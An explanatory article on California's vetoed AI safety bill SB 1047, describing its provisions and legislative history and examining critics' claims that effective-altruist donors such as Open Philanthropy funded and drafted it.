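# The Portrayal of California's SB 1047 as an Effective-Altruist Bill

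## The bill, its sponsors and effective altruism

California's Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have imposed safety duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and both houses of the legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Some opponents focused more on the bill's origins than on its provisions. They claimed that effective altruists had funded, written or inspired it, and that Californians should distrust it for that reason.

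Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. One part of the movement gives priority to preventing catastrophes that could end civilisation, including those that advanced AI might cause. The charge that SB 1047 was an effective-altruist bill mixed claims about money, authorship and motive, which are easier to judge knowing what the bill said.

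### What the bill required

The version sent to the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". These were models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, where the developer estimated that this computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had used the same number of operations as the threshold for reporting to the federal government, and Wiener said his bill drew heavily on that order.

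The bill had a separate rule for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data, which usually costs far less than training from scratch. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would have taken on duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. From 2027, a state body called the Government Operations Agency would have updated both operation thresholds by regulation. It could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation.

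Most of the bill's duties depended on its definition of "critical harm". The definition covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered losses on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Other harms of comparable severity counted too. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. In practice, it also excluded biased hiring software and deepfakes, which other California bills addressed. The text never uses the words "extinction" or "existential", though the clause on models acting with little oversight comes close to the fear of an AI system that escapes control.

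The bill required a developer, before training began, to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the capability for a full shutdown, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, how those tests accounted for later modifications by other people, and the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down. Its commitments had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had kept them. Senior staff were responsible for compliance. The developer had to publish the protocol with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, but the state Attorney General could request the full version.

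The shutdown duty was narrower than the nickname "kill switch" suggests. It covered the training run and any copies the developer controlled, but not copies that others had downloaded from an open release.

A second set of duties applied before release. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. After release, the developer needed an outside audit every year from January 2026 and an annual statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Developers also had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. These included the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained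 model) and a model acting on its own without a user's request, but only if the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

The bill protected employees who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that a developer was breaking the rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This part of the bill was broader than the rest. It covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks, and it protected a covered developer's employees when they reported concerns about any AI model, including one below the thresholds. The bill also required companies to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

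The bill required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model. It defined such a cluster as one with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

Enforcement lay mainly with the Attorney General, who could sue for damages, a court order and civil penalties. A developer could be fined up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for a later one. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, that means at most about $10 million and $30 million. But these penalties applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety, so a company that had only written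 a poor protocol risked little more than a court order.

The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster to widen access to computing power for researchers and start-ups. The cluster would preferably be within the University of California, and the bill required a consortium of 14 members to deliver a plan by January 2026. All of this depended on the legislature funding it in a later budget.

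### From intent bill to veto

Wiener first introduced SB 294 in September 2023. It was an intent bill, which California legislators use to announce the outline of a law before writing its detailed provisions. He introduced SB 1047 five months later.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Wiener puts forward the intent bill SB 294 |
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 21 May 2024 | The Senate passes the bill, 32–1 |
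| 18 June 2024 | The Assembly's privacy committee hears the bill |
| 15 August 2024 | Wiener announces the last large set of amendments; the new text follows on 19 August |
| 28 August 2024 | The Assembly passes the bill, 48–16 |
| 29 August 2024 | The Senate accepts the Assembly's amendments, 30–9 |
| 9 September 2024 | The bill reaches the governor's desk |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes the bill |

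The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for the June hearing, confirms the first Senate count, and the version history in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) gives the dates of the later drafts. Published counts of the Assembly vote differ, probably because members who miss a roll call can add their names later the same day by unanimous consent. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) for 28 August shows that seven members added an aye and seven a no on SB 1047. Without those fourteen votes, the final 48–16 count would be 41–9, which is presumably what a reporter in the chamber would have written down.

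Party lines do not explain the result very well. Six of the seven late no votes came from Democrats, Wiener's own party, and FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), lists the Republicans Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis among the ayes. In the Senate, opposition grew from one vote in May to nine in August, although the bill had become milder by then.

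*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes that made the bill milder. Nathan Calvin wrote it for the CAIS Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, so his description of the changes as improvements is not impartial. Earlier drafts would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, to receive developers' certifications, issue safety guidance and adjust the computing threshold. Wiener dropped it and gave its main tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency, overseen by a Board of Frontier Models that grew from five members to nine. He also limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger, added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, and removed a rule that would have required developers and cloud providers to charge uniform prices.

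Other changes made the bill stricter. It now required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, rather than send them only to the regulator, and imposed civil penalties on auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings.

The perjury clause had caused the most heated argument. Earlier drafts required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and critics warned that an honest mistake about a model's safety could send an engineer to prison. Brookings, the Washington research institute, described as hyperbole a claim that the Frontier Model Division would be able to "throw model developers in jail for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". Wiener removed the penalty anyway. According to Calvin, this left only the ordinary law on filing false documents with a public agency, with no new criminal liability.

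Another change looked smaller but may have mattered more to the lawyers. Earlier drafts required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, while the final text required them to take "reasonable care" to prevent such risks. Brookings observed that reasonable assurance was probably the stricter standard, but courts had little experience with it, whereas they have applied reasonable care for centuries. It concluded that the amendment likely made the bill more legally certain but somewhat less rigorous. Developers would likely have faced the care standard even without SB 1047. In its analysis of an early version, the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited the existing rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care or skill.

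The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the August changes weakened the bill but improved its chances in the Assembly. The changes also make the date of any criticism important, because objections to the perjury clause or the Frontier Model Division applied to the bill in July but not in September.

### Author and sponsors

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it through the two houses. A sponsor is an outside group that proposes the bill, or helps to draft and promote it. This confuses people who know Congress, where the sponsor is the member who introduces a bill. Bill trackers add to the confusion. FastDemocracy, for example, lists a coauthor, who is a fellow legislator, under the heading "Sponsors". Unions, trade associations and charities routinely sponsor bills in California, and the arrangement is public. An advocacy group's help with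 the text of SB 1047 would therefore not by itself set the bill apart from many others, although opponents could still ask who the group was and who funded it.

Wiener, the bill's author, is a Democrat who represented San Francisco, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies most likely to fall under it. Before SB 1047, he was known mainly for housing legislation.

Three organisations sponsored the bill. The CAIS Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco research nonprofit directed by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks. Critics who called SB 1047 an effective-altruist bill pointed mainly to this sponsor, because the center had received grants from the movement's largest funder. Encode Justice, which later shortened its name to Encode, is a youth-led group that Sneha Revanur started in 2020, while still at school, to campaign against algorithmic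 risk scores in bail decisions. Economic Security Project Action, which worked on the bill through its California branch, campaigns for guaranteed income and against concentrated corporate power. CalCompute was the part of the bill closest to its usual concerns.

### Effective altruism and its largest funder

Effective altruism took shape at Oxford around 2009, when the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded a society whose members pledged a tenth of their income to charity. They reasoned that some charities achieve many times more per dollar than others, so donors who care about results should compare them. In the early years, the movement mostly favoured malaria nets and deworming pills. Later, many in the movement came to think that reducing existential risk would do more good per dollar.

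An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other catastrophe from which civilisation could never recover. People who prioritise these risks argue that, with eight billion people alive, a project that lowered the chance of extinction this century by one in 100,000 would save 80,000 lives in expectation. Many effective altruists also count the future generations that would otherwise never exist, which makes the total enormous. Critics answer that nobody can measure a change that small in the probability of an event that has never happened, and that these calculations can make almost any present-day problem look trivial. The dispute bears on AI because many effective altruists regard AI as the most likely source of such a catastrophe.

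Effective altruists are far from alone in worrying that AI could cause human extinction. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and technology executives, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis of SB 1047 with a letter in which current and former employees of leading AI companies also mentioned human extinction. Many effective altruists, meanwhile, work on poverty or farm animals and have little to do with AI.

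Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2024 it was the largest funder of AI safety work with links to effective altruism. It also funded global health programmes and scientific research. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

Supporters of SB 1047 could acknowledge these connections openly. Effective altruists had studied catastrophic risk from AI for years before most legislators had heard of it, and a foundation that sells no AI models has less obvious reason to bias its advice than a company that does. Opponents could reply that if the bill grew out of a philosophy most Californians had never heard of and might well reject, legislators had grounds to ask whether Californians shared its priorities. A single wealthy donor funding several organisations can also make a small camp look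 like a broad coalition. The movement's reputation had suffered badly by then because Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had been its most famous donor, had been convicted of fraud.

A 72-hour deadline for reporting a stolen model would have worked the same way whoever proposed it. A rule's origins matter more where the text leaves room for judgement, as SB 1047 did in the agency's guidance on "unreasonable risk" and its yearly revision of the computing thresholds. The Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve both, and the bill reserved one of the board's nine seats for an expert in AI safety, a field in which Open Philanthropy funded much of the work. But the sponsors would have had no say over that seat, which the governor would have filled, subject to Senate confirmation.

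## 2023 to early 2024: how effective altruism became a charge in AI policy

Eight months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, opponents of AI regulation were already asking who paid for AI safety work. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI start-ups, made an influential early version of the argument in an essay of nearly 7,000 words published on 6 June 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world,'*). Later that month, he said that a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

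### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) borrowed a model that the economist Bruce Yandle proposed in 1983. Yandle noticed that some regulations are supported both by people who think the rule is right and by people who profit from it. Andreessen illustrated this with Prohibition. Baptists wanted it because they believed alcohol was ruining society, and bootleggers profited from it because it closed their legal competitors. In AI, he wrote, the Baptists are those who sincerely fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source rivals.

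Andreessen's bootleggers, the people with money at stake, were at first executives, but he then extended the label to some researchers. Anyone who receives a salary or grants to "foster AI panic", he wrote, is probably a bootlegger. He said of AI safety experts, AI ethicists and risk researchers that "they are paid to be doomers", and that readers should treat their statements accordingly. He also faulted the sincere advocates, the Baptists, because in his account they give cover to the bootleggers, who usually win. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis. Its supporters had wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", and he said those banks had since grown much larger.

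Someone could apply this reasoning to any bill. If a donor who fears an AI catastrophe pays the staff of an organisation that supports the bill, a critic can argue that the staff have a financial interest in the fear and that legislators should discount their testimony. If the staff turn out to be sincere, the critic can argue that large companies will bend the rule to their own ends anyway. A critic who accepts each step can reject the bill after seeing only a list of grants, without reading the bill itself.

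The argument is weakest on pay. A bootlegger earns more if the law passes, while a researcher on a grant usually draws the same salary either way. Donors also tend to choose people who already share their concerns, so the researcher may have held the belief before receiving the grant. Researchers still have some incentive, because an institute whose main donor worries about extinction would find it awkward to announce that the danger had passed. Such incentives are an equally good reason to check the claims of the institute and those of an investor whose companies would have to follow the rules.

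Andreessen's essay claimed that some critics were paid to raise alarm about AI, but at least one of its sources gave this claim little support. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, followed one of its links on paid critics and found a project by researchers whom Stanford already employed. They had described many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern.

Andreessen wrote in the essay that attacking motives was not enough, and he argued separately that AI is a computer program with no goals of its own and that nobody can test predictions of extinction. He also wrote that "AI risk" had become a cult whose wealthy donors had included Sam Bankman-Fried "until recently". The passage does not name effective altruism, but it links to a Fortune article about Bankman-Fried and the movement. *The Precautionary Empire*, a later essay from Andreessen's firm, a16z, credits him with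 highlighting the economic model and describes campaigns for AI oversight as often "a well-funded effort to tilt the playing field against upstarts".

### Politico's investigations

Andreessen asserted that money lay behind the alarm but did little to trace it. The news organisation Politico did so in an October 2023 investigation of fellows from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places people with technical expertise in government offices and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows.

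The fellows were well placed to influence AI policy. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was leading Congress's inquiry into AI regulation, and his three main allies on the subject, one Democrat and two Republicans, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently announced plans for licensing AI developers. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two congressional committees involved in AI rules.

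Politico inferred from this that the fellows had close ties to "a powerful influence network" that was pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks. It also reported critics' fear that this push would divert Congress from rules that would constrain technology companies sooner. The placements show access, but Lazzaro's account contains no case of influence, such as a fellow writing a clause or a senator changing position on a fellow's advice.

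The investigation also pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies, which raised a more ordinary conflict of interest that critics could question whatever their views on human extinction. The foundation had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied in a 2023 interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* He acknowledged that Open Philanthropy had incubated the fellowship and given almost $3 million for the 2022 class, but said he had run it independently from the start. Fellows trained part-time for about ten weeks, and then they and the host offices chose each other. He said Horizon took no policy positions and its rules required it to refuse donors who wanted to use the programme to influence specific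 policy outcomes. Some fellows had nothing to do with AI catastrophe; one had helped run the federal programme that gave out free Covid tests and masks.

This answers the suspicion that Open Philanthropy gave the fellows instructions. It is less convincing about how fellows were selected, because a donor does not have to instruct anyone if a programme mostly attracts people who already agree with the donor. Zwetsloot said Horizon looked for a variety of perspectives.

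Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, likewise said the foundation was separate from Horizon and denied that it had a say in choosing or placing fellows, according to The New American, a right-wing magazine that retold the story in October 2023. Levine also argued that rules for the most advanced models would fall hardest on rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not restrict start-ups.

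Either side can cite the spending figures. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, while Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. But Horizon was a small part of what Open Philanthropy funded. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, which appeared the same month, put the foundation's total spending on preventing harm from future AI models at more than $330 million. Semafor also identified a new group outside the network, Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose founder said he was paying for it entirely himself.

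Other outlets interpreted the findings through their own politics. Lazzaro presented the fellowships as another case of Silicon Valley buying access, alongside corporate lobbying. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, described Open Philanthropy as "left-wing billionaire-backed". Coverage continued, and the Washington Examiner later named the movement in a headline, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

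In December 2023 Politico reported on the RAND Corporation, a large research institute that advises the government. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) relayed the claims that RAND had done much to draft President Biden's order on AI and that effective altruism had heavily influenced the result. RAND's spokesman replied that the institute exists to do research and share it. Open Philanthropy's grant record, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, shows a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023, which RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend at his discretion. Biden signed the order on 30 October, so the gift is weak evidence that anyone paid for the drafting, although it does show how much the foundation trusted Matheny.

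The RAND story mattered to California because SB 1047 would use the same computing threshold as the order. Anyone who accepted Politico's account of the order had a reason to suspect the bill before Wiener introduced it.

### Two complaints with opposite remedies

Politico's reporting drew on an older complaint, largely from the left, that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Researchers who studied biased hiring tools or faulty facial recognition had fought for years to get legislators' attention. They feared that Congress would spend its limited time on hypothetical disasters and leave companies free to keep selling flawed products. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, complained of a push to make long-term risk everyone's only concern.

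A second complaint, mostly from developers and investors, concerned open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. A developer cannot recall these copies or supervise how others use them, so a law that held the developer responsible for later misuse could make open release too risky. Companies that keep their models on their own servers would have much less trouble complying. On this view, safety rules protected OpenAI and its closest competitors, whatever their proponents intended.

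The first group wanted more regulation of AI companies, and the second wanted less. Andreessen had no sympathy for the first group. In his essay, he treats concern about hate speech and misinformation as another form of doom-mongering, and the people who raise it as would-be "thought police". Yet both groups could describe their opponents in much the same way, as a well-funded circle whose speculative fears suited the largest AI companies.

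Deborah Raji, a researcher best known for work on bias in facial recognition, combined the two complaints. As The New American reported it, her objection to AI licensing was close to Andreessen's. She said that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime and that it would entrench existing monopolies. The magazine added that she believed Open Philanthropy wanted licensing because it would favour companies in its own network. Her point about monopolies can be right even if she is wrong about Open Philanthropy's motive. Many people who fear dangerous AI would support licensing because it limits who can build it, regardless of who profits.

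### Bankman-Fried and the OpenAI board

Two events in November 2023 made a connection with effective altruism much more damaging. On 2 November a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy over billions of dollars that customers lost at FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange. He had said for years that he was making money to give it away, and leading effective altruists had held him up as an example. Critics could now cite him to argue that the movement excused bad conduct for the sake of a grand purpose. Many effective altruists had lost grants or savings in the collapse and condemned him, but that did little to separate them from him in public.

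On 17 November OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all of the company's staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. Two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism. The board did not mention the movement or any dangerous model in its statement, but many commentators in the technology industry decided that believers in AI doom had nearly destroyed a successful company. Investors probably found this more alarming than Bankman-Fried's fraud, because they knew how to guard against fraud, whereas the OpenAI directors had used their legal powers.

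Both affairs were soon cited in arguments about other people. A letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee later posted on its website, questioned RAND's part in the Biden order. It listed his seat on the trust that oversees Anthropic, then noted that McCauley, who also worked at RAND, had just left OpenAI's board. The letter called her an "effective altruism advocate" and included her connection with the movement among its reasons to doubt RAND, but did not claim that she had worked on the order.

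### Alliance for the Future and the first attacks on the bill

*AI Doomsayers Funded by Billionaires Are Ramping Up Their Efforts* (Schonauer, 2024) noted another Politico report in early March 2024, within a month of Wiener introducing SB 1047. Politico reported that two nonprofits with billionaire backing, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, had begun to lobby Washington directly about extinction risk. The Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's sponsors. According to Politico, many critics saw the lobbying as a smokescreen for heading off regulation and competition.

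In early 2024, opponents of this lobbying set up their own organisation in Washington, Alliance for the Future. Its founder was Brian Chau, a machine learning engineer and writer. Upstream's *Brian Chau on Spreading Informed AI Optimism* (2024), a podcast episode from 26 April, describes the organisation as recent, and the organisation's manifesto refers to the February controversy over Google's Gemini model. The manifesto quotes Andreessen and warns of "highly-motivated, well-funded activists" with billions of dollars behind them. It opposes new agencies and licensing schemes as regulatory capture, and proposes that the law punish people who misuse AI and leave the technology alone, pointing out that nobody punishes every C++ programmer because one of them wrote a program to commit fraud.

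Chau's opponents also used personal criticism. Transformer's *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks* quoted a January 2024 post in which he falsely called George Floyd a "domestic abuser". Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, had once run communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Alliance for the Future website now lists Chau as its former executive director.

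Chau explicitly attacked SB 1047 in these terms in *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, an article in his newsletter, From the New World. Its contents show that he wrote it after the August 2024 amendments. He said the bill served the fears of "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who paid the salaries at its co-sponsor. He did not explain the phrase, which suggests that his readers had met the charge before. Andreessen's model included bootleggers who expected to make money from regulation, but Chau did not say how the donors would profit from SB 1047 and instead held their funding against the bill because of their beliefs.

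Chau defended the broader suspicion in another From the New World post, written before the veto. It quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who recalled that when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, "almost all the groups doing policy work on AI were led by doomers". Legislators turned to these groups, Ball wrote, because nobody else had shown up. This is a better argument than the one about pay because it holds even if every researcher was honest. It also fits Zwetsloot's complaint that government lacked independent expertise. But "almost all" is too strong. About eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, the White House had published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which dealt mainly with discrimination, privacy and other present harms. Civil rights groups had worked on those subjects for years.

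Chau went further than Ball. He defined AI safety itself as "the fusion of Effective Altruism and pre-existing political interests to control AI", and he argued that effective altruists now talked about terrorism and national security to make their older fears acceptable. He had some evidence for this, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for two decades that AI could cause human extinction, had said that many people at other organisations agreed with it but gave the public a "watered-down version". But his definition could hardly be used to show that a bill was not effective-altruist. He could treat any mention of extinction as a sign of the bill's effective-altruist origins, and a bill that mentioned only weapons and cyberattacks, as SB 1047 mostly did, as an attempt to hide them.

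## Spring and summer 2024: the claim that effective altruists funded and wrote the bill

By mid-July 2024, the business magazine Fortune (2024) had reported, in an article on the fight over SB 1047, that Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and had well-known ties to a "controversial" movement. Within days, Pirate Wires, an online magazine about technology and politics, put Open Philanthropy's grants to CAIS at around $10 million.

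In August the same magazine published the fullest version of the charge, *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, by Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute in Virginia. Ball tried to explain why Wiener was pressing on despite opposition from investors, start-up founders and hundreds of academics. By his account, Wiener had turned for help to CAIS, which had by then received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, and CAIS had drafted the bill "in all but name". Ball wrote that Wiener was receptive because he had spent years campaigning for new housing alongside groups that Open Philanthropy also funded. He also argued that the bill gave many effective altruists what they wanted, because it would make open release of the most powerful models too risky for any company.

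Each of these claims could be true or false without the others, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

### The grants

Ball's figure is right, and if anything low. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5.16 million in November 2022. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna fund much of what Open Philanthropy recommends, lists two more: $4,025,729 in *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*, dated April, and $1,866,559 in *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*. Open Philanthropy had therefore given $9.19 million when Wiener put forward his intent bill in September 2023. The third grant brings the total to $11.05 million.

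Open Philanthropy called its October 2023 grant to CAIS an "exit grant" that would cover about a year of running costs, so it had apparently decided to stop funding CAIS four months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. A donor trying to get a bill passed would be unlikely to withdraw then. But that year covered almost the whole life of the bill, and the money helped keep CAIS going while its lobbying arm worked on the text. All three grants were for general support, and none mentions California or legislation.

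CAIS depended heavily on this one donor. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists $13.0 million in grants to CAIS in 2023 and 2024, about 71 per cent of it from Good Ventures. The list omits the exit grant, which would raise the share to about 74 per cent. It also omits gifts from individuals, so Good Ventures' share of CAIS's total income was probably somewhat lower. OpenAI's nonprofit, a smaller donor, gave $333,333 in 2024, the year OpenAI opposed the bill, so funding CAIS evidently did not ensure that CAIS would agree with the donor on SB 1047.

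Critics also brought up Bankman-Fried. Chau, in a Reason article he later quoted in From the New World, named him alongside Moskovitz as a billionaire who had heavily backed the AI safety movement. Nover reported in *Hard Numbers* during Bankman-Fried's 2023 trial that he had given CAIS $6.5 million the year before, and that FTX's bankruptcy managers were looking into whether they could recover the money.

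Cause IQ, which republishes nonprofits' tax filings, gives CAIS's total revenue for 2022 as $6.66 million. That is too little to include both the FTX money and Open Philanthropy's November grant, which total $11.66 million. Perhaps CAIS booked the FTX gift in 2022 and the Open Philanthropy grant in 2023, the year Grantable gives for it. Or it may have left the FTX money out of its revenue because it expected to have to return it. If CAIS kept the gift, Open Philanthropy supplied only about half of the institutional money on record, but the two donors with ties to effective altruism together supplied more than 80 per cent. FTX collapsed in November 2022, fifteen months before the bill existed, so its money may have helped to build CAIS but could have paid for lobbying on SB 1047 only if some was left over.

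All these grants went to the research nonprofit, but the bill's sponsor was the CAIS Action Fund. The Action Fund was very small, according to its 2023 tax filing, which Intellispect reproduces. It formed in July 2023, had two employees, raised $718,870 by the end of the year and spent $139,139 of it. Hendrycks was its unpaid president and worked five hours a week. The filing lists no donors. It reports no money from "related organizations", but that category depends on formal control, so the filing may not settle whether any of the center's money reached the Action Fund. Donors who share the movement's concerns may well have supplied the rest. Fortune mentioned a list of effective-altruist groups behind the bill that included some funded by Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and a longtime donor to AI safety work.

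Effective altruists did fund the center, but there is no public record of Open Philanthropy funding the bill's sponsor. The distinction matters more for tax law than for legislators, because Hendrycks led both organisations and the Action Fund drew most of its authority from the center's reputation.

Ball cites no grants to the other two sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, so his argument about money applies to only one of the bill's three sponsors.

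### Who wrote the text

Nobody disputes that the CAIS Action Fund helped write SB 1047. Ball's phrase "in all but name" is stronger than the reporting he cited. Gorrell (2024), in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA’s AI Bill*, wrote only that CAIS's lobbying arm "helped draft the bill". Most of that article was about Hendrycks's stake in the start-up Gray Swan.

Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, described the bill's origins on a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism. He said Wiener became interested in AI risk by talking to people in San Francisco, published the intent bill, and then looked for organisations that could help turn it into detailed legislation. He said the three sponsors put "technical meat on the bones". Calvin added that some legislators leave such work to their staff and outside groups, but Wiener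 was closely involved in the details and wanted to be sure he understood and agreed with the approach.

Calvin had an obvious interest in describing the senator this way, and his order of events is too simple. Gorrell quotes the Action Fund's counsel as saying that CAIS set up the lobbying arm "partially" because Wiener had contacted it. The Action Fund formed in July 2023, two months before the intent bill. If both statements are accurate, Wiener was in touch with CAIS before he published his outline, and CAIS could have influenced the outline as well as the detail, though this does not show that it wrote either. It would also mean that Wiener approached CAIS, which makes it less likely that donors sent lobbyists to find a willing senator.

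Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers among effective altruists, gave the supporters' account in Astral Codex Ten after the veto. A former girlfriend of his had explained AI risk to a state senator, and heard some months later that he had taken it to heart and was thinking about how to help. Alexander also cites a New York Times report that Wiener got the idea at "A.I. salons", where young researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology. Most of the rest of his account comes from anonymous supporters of the bill, and he is guessing when he says that CAIS supplied technical expertise. But he writes as a member of the camp, and he readily acknowledges that people in his circle helped to interest Wiener in the subject. It is fairly ordinary for a bill to begin with people talking to a senator in the city he represents.

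Alexander traces CalCompute, the public computing cluster, to Economic Security Project Action, which wanted the benefits of AI to reach more people. The group proposed the cluster so that academics could train useful models without going to investors. He writes that someone then made a deal to combine the two wish lists into one bill. At least one substantial part of SB 1047 therefore came from a progressive group concerned with economic power. Ball leaves this out of his account of the drafting.

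The amendments are better evidence of who wrote the bill than anyone's recollection, because many came from people who had no part in the original draft. Calvin went through them in late August on The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, a podcast episode that also featured Ball. The Assembly's privacy committee added guidance for auditors, which the appropriations committee later turned into formal rules. Anthropic had sent a letter offering support if Wiener made certain changes, and he and the sponsors accepted "a good fraction" of them, some in modified form. Calvin counted the removal of the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, among the most notable results, though the state's budget deficit was another reason for dropping it. Wiener told Lawfare that he had shown "a real willingness" to make significant changes.

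Anthropic had its own ties to Open Philanthropy, so it may not count as an outsider, but the committees had no such ties. Because of the committees' changes, "drafting it in all but name" describes the detailed provisions in the February text more fairly than it describes the bill that reached the governor. Even for the February text it is an exaggeration, because Wiener had set the aims and another sponsor had contributed CalCompute.

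### Wiener and the housing movement

Ball cites housing policy as evidence of an older relationship between Wiener and effective altruists. Wiener is a leading ally of the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which wants cities to allow more homes. Ball reports that Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to YIMBY efforts by late 2023. The nonprofit California YIMBY had received $500,000 of this by the time it sponsored SB 10, a Wiener housing bill that Newsom signed in 2021. Ball concludes that it is "not surprising" that Wiener shares the effective altruists' position on AI.

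These grants went to an advocacy group for work on housing, and Wiener had been promoting housing bills since at least 2018. An organisation that wants more homes in California will naturally side with the state senator best known for trying to get them built. The overlap may have made introductions easier and given Wiener a good opinion of the donor. Ball offers no evidence that anyone used the housing campaign to discuss AI, or that Wiener owed Open Philanthropy anything for supporting laws he already wanted.

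The essay also contains a rival explanation, though Ball presents it as the other half of the same story. He argues that California's legislators see themselves as the country's technology regulators, and he quotes Wiener on net neutrality: "Congress won't act. It's why we handle tech regulation in CA." A senator who already thought this way did not need much persuading about AI. This explanation seems stronger than the one based on housing grants, because it rests on Wiener's own words about a subject in which effective altruists had no particular interest.

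### Open models and the lower threshold

Ball argued that the bill's real purpose was to restrict open models. As evidence, he said that earlier in 2024 CAIS had proposed strict regulation of any model trained with more than 10^23 operations. He called such proposals de facto bans on open models larger than GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020.

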